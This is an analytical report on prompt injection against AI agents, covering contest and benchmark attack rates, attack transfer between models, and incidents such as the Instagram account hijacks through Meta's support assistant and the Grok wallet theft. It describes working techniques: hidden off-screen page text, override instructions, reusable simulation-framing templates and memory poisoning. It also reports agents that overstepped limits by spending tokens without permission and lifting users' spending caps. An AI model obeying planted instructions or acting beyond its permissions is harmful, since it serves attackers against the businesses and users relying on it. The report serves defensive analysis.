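These rates understate how often the agents did what the attacker wanted, because an attack that worked but left a trace in the reply usually counted as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and passed the prompt judge in about 53% of those cases, which gives its 8.5% rate. Opus 4.5 passed the judge in only 24% of such cases, so its 0.5% rate implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Concealment matters when somebody could still undo the damage, so for a bank transfer that nobody can recall,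 the rate of harmful actions is the relevant one.

#### Attacks that work on several models

An outsider usually can't practise on a company's own agent, but he can practise on another model and hope that the attack will work there too. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model they tested. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the strongest model, succeeded against the others 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. An attack that beats the strongest model will therefore probably work on many others, but an attacker learns little about a strong model by practising on a weak one.

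Some attacks also needed hardly any rewording for a new target. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical texts that presented the agent's situation as a simulation with a control panel. Together, the texts worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues think this points to a weakness that models share, probably in how developers train them to follow instructions. It also shows how much one skilled person can contribute, and a small number of participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

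#### Capability is a poor guide

The contest gives only weak evidence that more intelligent models are harder to fool. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31. That accounts for about a tenth of the variation between models, and with so few models it could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

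The pattern was more regular within a single developer's range of models. The attack success rate fell from 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more than raw capability. A finance director therefore can't infer from a model's general test scores that the model will resist a malicious invoice.

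#### An upper bound, with exceptions

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on "single-turn" vulnerability. Attackers in the contest could read the whole conversation up to the point where their text went in, and they knew the exact action they had to trigger, including the details of the tool call. A stranger writing to the furniture maker wouldn't know what else was in the inbox or what the company calls its payment tool. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off the extra filters that some of them use alongside their models.

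The single-turn format is an important limit. Each attacker could insert one piece of text, and the agent had one turn to act on it, so attackers could not adapt to its reply. Cisco, which sells security products, compared single-turn and multi-turn chat attacks on 15 proprietary models. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% with a single message and from 7.89% to 88.30% when the attacker could adapt over several. Cisco tested conversations rather than hidden instructions, but customer-service agents also face attackers who can keep trying over several messages.

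The rates are also averages over every attempt, including beginners' first guesses. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had succeeded against the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. The 0.5% rate for Opus 4.5 therefore mostly reflects how hard it is to find an attack that works, and an attacker who has found one can expect to succeed much more often.

### Newer models

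All 13 models in that contest are now old. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a leaderboard that covers models released up to November 2026, shows a much wider spread of results. PromptArmor planted attacks modelled on real ones in realistic professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The attacks were meant to cause serious damage, including data theft and ransomware. The table shows some of the 22 models.

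| Model | Developer | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

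Gemini 4 Carbon's true rate on these tests could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 4.6%, and Argon's from 1.4% to 7.2%, so their order could be luck. The gap between Carbon and Grok 4.5 is too large to be luck. These intervals account only for chance in the test runs, and PromptArmor's attacks may differ from those a particular company will face.

The leaderboard is labeled "k=5", and in tests like these k normally means the number of tries. Every rate on the leaderboard matches a whole number of successes out of 210, which would fit 42 test cases run five times each. If so, the figures are rates per try, and the true intervals are probably wider than the printed ones because five runs of the same case are not independent. The rates would equally fit 210 cases that each count as a success if any of five tries works, and then the rate for a single try would be lower.

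PromptArmor sells AI security and advertises the high success rates of its benchmark's attacks as a strength, so it has a reason to choose attacks that work. That makes the low success rates more persuasive than the high ones. Even so, attacks succeeded at least a third of the time against more than half of the 22 models, and newer models were not always safer. The success rate fell from 91.4% for Grok 4.5 to 33.3% for Grok 4.7, but rose from 31.4% for Kimi K3 to 50.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

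Gray Swan has also repeated its contests on a larger scale. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company offered $300,000 in prizes in October. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts in a contest in late November, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan's contests mix hidden instructions with jailbreaks, in which the user pushes a model to break its rules, so these rates are only a rough guide to business agents. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, had any success, which may be the most useful measure of how easy the attacks are.

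#### What the developers report

AI developers publish their own results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for the previous version, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it covers, but also that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

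Even if no attack succeeds in a test, the true success rate may be above zero. As a rule of thumb, it could be as high as 3/n after n independent trials, or about 2.3% after 129 trials. This limit applies only to attacks like the ones tested. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and none of the 720 runs succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of tries with an attack he had designed for that agent (Heaton, 2026, *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*).

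OpenAI reports direct attacks, which arrive in the chat, separately from indirect ones, which are the more relevant kind for an invoice agent. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) gives the success rates against GPT-5.6 Sol as about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) says OpenAI reported that the newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. It therefore failed against 0.01% of direct attacks and 2.87% of indirect ones, a rate almost 300 times as high.

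For Google's Gemini 4 models, the outside results above are the ones to use. Attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Carbon and 4.3% against Argon, the lowest rates on PromptArmor's leaderboard. A company that wants to show successful attacks has less reason to understate them than a developer testing its own model.

### Why the rates do not compare

Percentages from different tests shouldn't be combined into one ranking, such as one that puts GPT-6 Sol (2.87%) just behind Gemini 4 Carbon (2.4%). Attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 3.77% of OpenAI's indirect tests and 33.3% of PromptArmor's. That ninefold difference is larger than most differences between models in either test.

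The measured success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 depends heavily on what the testers count. The first, second and fifth rows below come from Dziemian and colleagues. The others come from a Gray Swan benchmark that uses strong attacks, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Unit counted, all for Claude Opus 4.5 | Attack success rate |
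|---|---|
| Every attempt in the contest | 0.5% |
| Attacks that had already beaten some model, run once more | 2.5% |
| One attempt with a very strong attack | 4.7% |
| Ten attempts, at least one success | 33.6% |
| Contest scenarios that anyone ever broke | 35.1% |
| 100 attempts, at least one success | 63% |

A vendor could honestly quote 0.5% and a critic 63%. The figure can be higher still when it counts agents instead of attempts. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes an earlier contest in which attackers made more than two million attempts on 50 agents and broke all of them. That is 100% of the agents, but the success rate per attempt could still have been low.

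Attack success rates also depend on the protection around the model. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that attacks on a browser agent built on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without Anthropic's extra safeguards and in 0.5% with them. A company that runs the same model in its own software may not get those safeguards, in which case the 31.5% figure is the better guide. Letting a model reason at length before it acts also changes the result, but not always in the same direction. It lowered Kimi K2's rate from 35% to 30% when Dziemian and colleagues reran the attacks, but attacks on the protected Opus 4.8 succeeded only when reasoning was switched on.

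Results also depend on who attacks. A fixed list of known attacks is the easiest test to pass. VentureBeat describes OpenAI's test of GPT-5.5 as this kind, and the model still had a failure rate of 3.7% (a robustness score of 0.963), up from 0.2% (0.998) for its predecessor. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 with an attacker that rewrites its attacks. Human contestants can also rewrite theirs, and they bring ideas that an automated attacker may not have.

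Researchers could make tests comparable by changing one thing at a time. In *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, Salbego (2026) proposes a method for doing this, developed in a study of 14 models. Until such methods are common, attack success rates are most useful for comparing models within a single test, and even then the uncertainty intervals may be too wide to distinguish models with similar rates.

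### What repeated attempts add up to

A fraudster who fails once can send another email, so a rate per attempt says little until one knows how many attempts he will make. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

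1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 0.5%, the rate for Opus 4.5 in the contest, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. His chance passes 50% at the 139th attempt. At 8.5%, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, it passes 50% at the eighth. Only malicious attempts that reach the agent count toward k, so the thousands of honest invoices the furniture maker may receive in a year don't increase it.

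The formula depends heavily on attempts being independent, which we can check against published results. The Decoder reports attack success rates against Opus 4.5 for one, ten and 100 attempts. VentureBeat reports rates for one and 200 attempts against a screen-operating agent built on Claude Opus 4.6, without safeguards.

| Model | Rate for one attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Testers measured |
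|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula, which assumes that attempts are independent, is fairly accurate for ten attempts but inaccurate for 100 or more. It predicts that attackers would pass a 78.6% success rate against Opus 4.6 by the eighth attempt, but they took 200 attempts to reach that rate. This is probably because some scenarios are much harder than others. Attackers succeed early in the easy scenarios, which raises the average, but keep failing in the hard ones.

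The contest figures for Opus 4.5, where attackers broke 13 of the 37 scenarios, show how large this effect can be. Suppose the other 24 were unbreakable and attackers spread their attempts evenly across all 37. An average success rate of 0.5% would then mean about 1.4% in the 13 weak scenarios and zero in the rest. For a scenario picked at random, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds would be about 33%, little more than half of what the formula gives. Whenever the odds differ between targets, putting the average rate into the formula overstates the share of targets that attackers will eventually break.

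Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. He learns from his failures, as OpenAI's attacking model did when it trained against a finished defender. He can also reuse what works. If an attack succeeds half the time, sending it a few more times is nearly sure to produce another success, and he can send the same text to every company with a similar agent. In the contest, successes against several models rose sharply around the time participants found reusable templates.

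Which error matters more depends on what the attacker can see. A customer who chats with a shop's agent gets an answer to every message and can adjust the next one within seconds. Someone who sends malicious invoices to the furniture maker may learn only that no money arrived, with almost no clue why. The formula could easily be too optimistic for the chat agent, but it is more likely to be too pessimistic for the invoice agent, unless the attacker can build a good copy of that agent to practise on.

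### Which agents are easy to deceive

Premise (2) was true of commercial web agents in early 2025, when a short post on Reddit was enough to deceive them. It is still true of agents built on many of the models companies can choose today. Nine in ten of PromptArmor's attacks succeeded against an agent built on Grok 4.5, and half succeeded against one built on Kimi K3.1 Pro. Someone with no special skill could copy a published attack and have a reasonable chance of deceiving agents like these.

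The strongest models usually resist a stranger who has only one or two attempts. Even attacks that specialists designed to cause damage succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon only about one time in forty. Most people who send a crude instruction to an agent that strong will fail, much as three-quarters of the contestants in November failed against every model they tried.

A skilled attacker with time to spare can succeed more often. Rehberger had to tailor his attack to one particular agent, but he then succeeded more than half the time against a product that had just passed 720 tests without a failure. Such attackers are rare and usually want a target worth the effort. A company whose agent can move large sums, or runs on software that thousands of other companies also use, should assume that one of them will try. A furniture maker whose agent pays known suppliers up to $400 is more likely to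 face an occasional crude attack, and how often that works depends greatly on the choice of model.

Nearly all of these rates measure how often an agent obeys instructions it should have ignored, so a low rate is no evidence that the agent would notice a forged invoice.

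## What attackers have done outside tests

The critics' third premise is that a deceived agent does serious harm because it acts with the company's authority. Contests and benchmarks can't settle this, because tricking a simulated assistant causes no real losses. Real events can, but news reports and incident databases often give thefts and laboratory experiments similar headlines. The table therefore sorts the cases into four grades by how much actually happened.

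| Grade | What happened | Main cases |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed loss | Somebody lost money, data or control of an account | Instagram accounts hijacked through Meta's support assistant; tokens taken from a wallet linked to the chatbot Grok |
| Attack in use | A threat actor tried it on real targets, but no loss through an agent is certain | Web pages that asked agents to buy a fake licence; a fake DeBank site; probably the unauthorised Cline release |
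| Repaired flaw | Researchers found a weakness in a working product, and its maker fixed it | EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot; Copilot Studio and Agentforce; bunq's assistant |
| Demonstration | Researchers misled an agent under conditions they controlled | Claude for Chrome and three others in July 2026; spending caps in November 2026 |

### Confirmed losses

In spring 2026, attackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to hand them over. Meta had launched the assistant in March, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. The Decoder describes how the attack worked.

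1. The attacker used a VPN, which disguises a computer's location, to appear to be in the account owner's region.
2. He started a password reset and asked the assistant to change the email address on the account, promising to send back the confirmation code.
3. The assistant sent an eight-digit code to the new address, which was his own.
4. He then received a link to reset the password.

The code proved only that attackers could read their own email. Some accounts also triggered an automated identity check, which attackers reportedly passed with selfie videos they generated from the owners' public photos.

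Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions for getting Meta's AI support bot to hand over Instagram accounts spread on Telegram on May 31, and that hijackers briefly posted pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official. Malwarebytes' *Meta's AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) names the retailer Sephora as another victim. Hijackers also advertised stolen account names for sale. Two of the names reportedly had a combined market value of over $1 million, though this is an estimate of their sale price, not a known loss. Meta's spokesperson said the company had fixed the problem, but more users reported losing access the next day.

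This case directly supports the premise that attackers can deceive AI agents. The attacker could not change the email address on a stranger's account himself, so he persuaded the assistant to do it just by falsely claiming to be the owner. He used no hidden instructions, so Meta would have had no warning from a low rate of successful prompt injections.

The clearest loss of money came in May 2026 and involved two AI systems. Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers posts on the social network X. Bankr moves cryptocurrency on instructions posted there and automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that an attacker gave Grok's wallet a membership token, which switched on full transfer powers, and then posted a message that led Grok to order a transfer. According to the AI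 Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the message was reportedly in Morse code, and the attacker asked Grok to translate it and pass it on to Bankr's bot. Bankr then sent the attacker three billion DRB tokens.

Estimates of the tokens' value range from about $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr says about 80% of the funds have been returned. A group from the DRB community says the attacker offered to return them only after the community had obtained his personal details.

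On this account, Grok only translated a message and passed it on. The money moved because Bankr's bot treated Grok's post as an order from the wallet's owner, which made the bot a confused deputy. An earlier version of the bot had ignored Grok's posts to prevent this kind of attack, but Bankr dropped that rule when it rewrote the software. The furniture maker could lose a safeguard the same way if its vendor rebuilt the invoice agent.

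A larger transfer is too doubtful to count. According to *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger tokens worth $441,000 after he asked for a small donation. The size of the gift was the bot's own mistake. The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC carried a report that it was unclear whether someone had staged the transfer to promote the token. Adding the $441,000 to the Grok case would more than triple the total.

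Two reports from the autumn of 2026 do not describe real attacks, though they sound like further thefts. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a research model that spent test tokens of little value without permission, but no attacker was involved. *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (PYMNTS, 2026) covers a demonstration at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten leading models bypassed their users' policies to lift spending caps. Nobody stole anything, but the result suggests that a spending cap gives little protection if the agent can raise it.

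### Attacks in use

By July 2026 the security company Zscaler had documented two campaigns against agents that browse the web. The first, described in Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, tried to make agents buy a worthless $3 developer licence. The attacker built a website that looked like documentation for a piece of Python software, and filled it with search terms so that agents looking for help with a coding problem would find it. Some of the text was far off the left edge of the screen, where a person would not see it but an agent reading the page's code would. This hidden text presented buying the licence as the routine way to fix an error. The site offered payment by card or cryptocurrency, and generated a fake licence key for anyone who paid in cryptocurrency.

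Zscaler tested the page on an agent that had a payment tool, no spending limit and no real money. The agent paid when it ran on four of 26 models, and those four are now old: two versions of Meta's Llama 3, Gemini 3 Flash, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also did worst in the Gray Swan contest.

No one has confirmed a loss from this campaign. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amount requested on the page, and Zscaler suggests they may have come from earlier attacks. Card payments would not appear in that wallet, so some agents may have paid by card without anyone finding out. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, an entry written by an AI system, attributes "financial losses" to the campaigns, but Zscaler's report does not support that claim.

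The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The fake site contained hidden instructions for AI models to ignore their previous directions and rank the site first for searches such as "DeBank Login". An agent that followed them could send its user to the fraudster's page. When Zscaler supplied the official site for comparison, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. A trusted record for comparison was enough to stop this attack, and the furniture maker's invoice agent also has one, the bank details on file.

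#### Tools for sale

By August 2026 criminals were also selling tools for attacking agents. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes programs that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions, sold on closed forums from about $150 a month. Calendar invitations are perhaps the most worrying because some calendars add them automatically, so an agent might read one before the recipient has accepted or even seen it. One example contained hidden instructions to upload financial data to the attacker and then delete the instructions.

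Proofpoint, which sells email security, calls these tools "still experimental". One tool put its instructions in a part of a PDF that an agent may never process. The adverts show that criminals expect to find buyers, but they aren't evidence that any buyer has stolen from anyone.

#### What the detection figures count

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) comes closest to showing a trend. The company's security products scan the prompts that AI systems receive for malicious text. Between March and May 2026, the detection rate for long malicious prompts rose about fivefold, to nearly 1% of everything observed, while the rate for short ones stayed broadly stable. Length matters because an indirect injection usually arrives inside a document or web page, while an attack typed into a chat can be short.

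The figure is a rate of detections, so it does not measure how many attacks succeeded or how many detections were criminal attacks rather than tests or false alarms. Check Point Research also notes that prompts were getting longer as companies adopted agents. That alone could produce more detections, because scanners had more text to check. The data also cover only three months and come from one vendor, so they are suggestive at best.

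Counting malicious pages avoids some of these problems. Check Point Research cites a study of 1.2 billion web addresses that found planted instructions at about 15,300 of them, or roughly one in 78,000. Many of the instructions were sabotage, or marketing meant to make an AI system describe a product more favourably. Other researchers verified ten cases aimed at fraud, destroying data or stealing access keys for AI services.

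Some ordinary businesses also plant instructions for AI assistants. Microsoft found 50 cases, from 31 companies, of instructions hidden in "Summarize with AI" links. Clicking one of these links left a lasting note in the assistant's memory to treat the company as a trusted source. An agent that later relied on such a note to choose a supplier would be serving the company that planted it instead of the business using the agent, even though the company was not trying to break into anything.

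#### The Cline release

The hardest case to grade is that of Cline, a company that makes an AI coding tool. It used an agent to sort problem reports, which anyone could file on its public GitHub page. On February 9, 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could put instructions to this agent in a report's title. The agent could run commands, and it shared temporary storage with the system that publishes new versions of Cline. An attacker could therefore use a problem report to get the keys for releasing software in Cline's name.

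Eight days later, someone used a stolen key to release an unauthorised version. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says the version was available for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, but delivered no malicious code. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that the intruder exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the key was stolen. The attacker probably got in through the agent, but it is too early to call this a confirmed loss through a deceived agent.

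### Repaired flaws and demonstrations

EchoLeak, a flaw in the workplace assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how much a deceived agent with broad access could give away. An attacker could send an employee an email that, even unopened, could lead Copilot to send the attacker files from the company's shared storage when it read the mailbox for a routine summary. Hive Security, a security blog, says the flaw was discovered in June 2025 and rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. It calls EchoLeak the first demonstrated attack of its kind on a working AI product that required no click from the victim. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

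The following spring, the security firm Capsule Security found similar weaknesses in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce, which companies use to build their own agents. Text entered in a public web form could make these agents leak company data, and both vendors issued patches. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026) describes only vulnerabilities, although its title suggests thefts. The two-cent payment at bunq is the same kind of case, a flaw that testers found and the bank fixed.

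*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that each broke an AI agent in a different way within about ten days in July 2026, one of them by poisoning its memory. Another team, at Manifold Security, attacked Claude for Chrome, an assistant that works inside the browser. The assistant waits for the user to click before it starts one of nine built-in tasks, but it did not check that the click was real. Another browser extension could forge a click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. The flaw was in the software around the model, so training the model to resist malicious text would not prevent this attack.

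Attacks on an agent's memory can build gradually. In a demonstration by Check Point's researchers, a user with no special privileges chatted with an OpenClaw agent on the messaging service Discord and slowly filled its long-term memory with notes. Eventually the agent ranked his requests above its own rules and ran a fake "system update" that gave him control of the computer. It had refused the same command before the notes built up, so it would have passed a safety test that tried the command only once.

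### Why the known losses look small

Attackers in the Gray Swan contest succeeded more than 8,000 times, while the clearest theft through a deceived agent in real life involved less than $200,000, most of which came back. The two figures measure different things. A test measures how often an attack works once it has reached an agent. The losses that the public hears about depend on much more:

known losses = N × p × L × d × r

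N is the number of attacks that reach agents, and p is the share of those that succeed. L is the average loss from a successful attack. Of the money lost, d is the share that victims notice, and r is the share of noticed losses that they report. Of these five quantities, tests estimate only p.

A small total of publicly known losses is compatible with very different amounts of real damage. For example, if 100,000 attacks reach agents, 5% succeed, and each success costs $50, victims lose $250,000. If they notice half of that loss and report a tenth of what they notice, the public hears about $12,500. The public would hear about the same amount if only 5,000 attacks had reached agents, with the same success rate and cost per success, and victims had noticed and reported every loss.

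One explanation for the gap is that agents still have little authority, which keeps L low. The confirmed cases fit this explanation well. Meta's assistant could change the email address on an account, and the attacker on Bankr had to switch on the wallet's transfer powers before deception was worthwhile. Zscaler's test agent could spend without limit, which few companies would allow. But the PYMNTS and Kyndryl surveys differ on how common such limits are.

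Attackers may also have easier targets, which would keep N low. Proofpoint suggests, while calling it speculation, that criminals have little reason to change their methods when deceiving people still works so well. The fake licence site is consistent with this, since it offered human visitors the same $3 licence. But criminals can change methods quickly. The unauthorised Cline release came eight days after Khan's disclosure, and the instructions for hijacking Instagram accounts spread over Telegram within a weekend.

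If concealed attacks go unnoticed, the real losses are larger than the known ones. Malwarebytes reports that attackers had been abusing Meta's assistant for months before the emergency patch. The problem became widely known only after pro-Iranian images appeared on a former president's official account. The Grok theft was also easy to notice because it happened on a public social network and a public transaction ledger. A $3 charge for a software licence is far easier to miss, and so is the copying of a file, because the original stays in place. The organisers of the Gray Swan contest required entrants to conceal their attacks because of this risk.

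The evidence on under-reporting is the most limited. A company that has lost money through its agent has reasons to keep quiet, but Cline published its own account of an embarrassing incident. Misclassification may matter as much as silence. If the invoice agent pays a forged bill, the furniture maker's accountant will probably record it as invoice fraud, and it won't appear in any database of AI incidents. The OECD's monitor collects cases automatically from news coverage, so it can miss such a loss and also count thefts that never happened.

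Companies tend to notice large unexplained payments when they reconcile their accounts, so the scarcity of reported thefts of money is probably due mostly to agents' limited authority and to attackers having easier targets. Undetected attacks are a better explanation for the scarcity of reported data theft. If past losses were low because agents could do little, they are a poor guide to losses once a company lets its agent make payments.

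Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by running decoy agents with realistic mailboxes and seemingly valuable accounts, publishing their addresses, and counting the attacks that arrive. If hardly anyone attacks them, criminals are busy with other targets. If many attacks deceive decoys that can only read, but achieve nothing, limited authority is keeping losses down. Security vendors already see real attacks, and their detection figures would be much more useful if they included what the agent did next.

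To find concealed attacks, companies would have to check their logs. They could compare a random sample of their agents' past actions with the original emails, invoices and web pages, including any hidden text. If a company found deceptions that nobody had noticed, it could estimate how many more it had missed. Measuring how many known attacks go unreported publicly requires confidential records, such as insurance claims or fraud reports to banks, with a note of whether an AI agent made the payment. If those records contained far more cases than public records, under-reporting would explain a large part of the gap.

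## Whether employees are harder to deceive

Defenders of AI agents reply that people fall for fraud too. If the furniture maker takes invoices away from its agent, a clerk will have to process them, so the agent only needs to be harder to deceive than the clerk. Clerks are vulnerable to business email compromise, in which a criminal imitates or takes over a business mailbox to redirect payments. IC3, the FBI's centre for internet crime complaints, puts reported losses from this fraud at $3 billion in 2025. According to CyberScoop, most of the money went by wire transfer.

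That is roughly 15,000 times the value of the tokens in the Grok theft. But people handle far more payments than agents do, and criminals have had decades to practise deceiving them, so the totals don't show which is easier to deceive. To compare them, we need to know how often each falls for an attempted fraud.

### How often staff fall for phishing

The best figures on how often employees are deceived come from employers who send their staff simulated phishing emails. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports on ten rounds of these emails, sent over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation. Click rates depended heavily on the email's subject. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked a link to update a password, but about 31% clicked one about a new vacation policy. By the end, more than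 half the staff had clicked at least once.

Training hardly helped. Ho and colleagues randomly assigned some employees to receive training whenever they clicked on a simulated phishing email, and these employees fell for the emails only about two percentage points less often than a control group. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study at another company, found that such training works mainly as a reminder, because few employees read the material. It concluded that employees fall for phishing more from inattention than from lack of knowledge.

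Some employees also report attacks. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that 20% of recipients reported simulated phishing emails, and 11% of those who clicked on one also reported it. This is a strength of a human workforce, since one report can protect everyone else.

People do worse when phishing emails closely resemble real ones. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of workplace emails, one legitimate and one phishing, on the same subject and in a similar tone. After brief training, 30 participants mistook 25.3% of the phishing emails for legitimate ones and 11.2% of the legitimate emails for phishing.

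Language models also make both kinds of error. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), Grok-3 caught every phishing email in English but also flagged 24.1% of the legitimate ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 caught 88.9% and flagged 2.4%. The emails differed from those in the human study, and both models are now old, so we can't conclude from these results whether people or models are better at the task.

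Comparisons between employees and AI agents can easily be skewed against either. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) cites human failure rates of about 9% to 20% in simulations and reports that email agents can fail more than 97% of the time. But the 97% figure comes from instructions optimised to make the agents fail, and nobody did the equivalent to the people.

None of these studies measures payment fraud. Someone who clicks on a link about vacation policy might still refuse to send $8,400 to a new account. The FBI's figures cover losses from payment fraud but leave out the attempts that clerks turned away.

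### People and agents in the same tests

A few experiments have tested people and agents on the same deceptions, but the deceptions were manipulative web designs, often called dark patterns, rather than scams. A typical example is a pre-ticked box that adds an expensive extra to an order.

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) compared 200 people with six agents, using 600 tasks on websites generated for the study and 100 based on real ones. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) compared 29 people with five agents on 55 live consumer websites to which the researchers had added manipulative designs. Most participants did not notice that the researchers had changed the websites.

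| Test | People misled | Agents misled |
|---|---|---|
| Cuvin and colleagues, generated sites | 31.0% | 59.6% to 78.5% |
| Cuvin and colleagues, real sites | 33.4% | 55.0% to 71.4% |
| Guo and colleagues (SusBench) | 32.5% | 31.7% for the best agent |

People did about equally well in both experiments, but the agents' performance differed between the two. One reason may be that Cuvin and colleagues let an agent attempt each generated task and used the results to make the design harder, which could favour tricks that work on agents. But that can't explain the gap on the real websites. Results also differed for fake signs of popularity, such as invented reviews, which misled Cuvin's agents in 60% to 94% of tasks. In SusBench, both people and agents usually avoided them.

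People and agents also seem to fail for different reasons. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen et al., 2025) found that people gave in out of habit or through mental shortcuts, while agents had blind spots in how they carried out a procedure and sometimes noticed a trick but finished the task anyway. Having a person supervise the agent improved the results but narrowed the supervisor's attention and increased their mental effort.

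*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) similarly found that models and people agreed only slightly about which replies in online debates were persuasive. Models gave more weight than people to signs of credibility and less to emotional appeals. A forged letterhead might therefore be more likely to deceive an agent than a clerk, and a desperate phone call less likely.

These experiments are not a sound test of the defenders' reply. Noticing a ticked box while shopping is a different task from examining a forged invoice as an accounts clerk, and the agents ran on models that are now old. No published experiment appears to have tested accounts staff and current agents on the same payment fraud.

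#### Agents facing real scams

Newer experiments use more realistic scams but have no human participants. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and gave agents ordinary tasks on them, such as booking a rental. Across six models, the share of sites on which agents took the harmful action ranged from 11% (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 35% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). Agents made payments much more often (28%) than they handed over passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet (2%), which is a concern for businesses that use agents to pay invoices.

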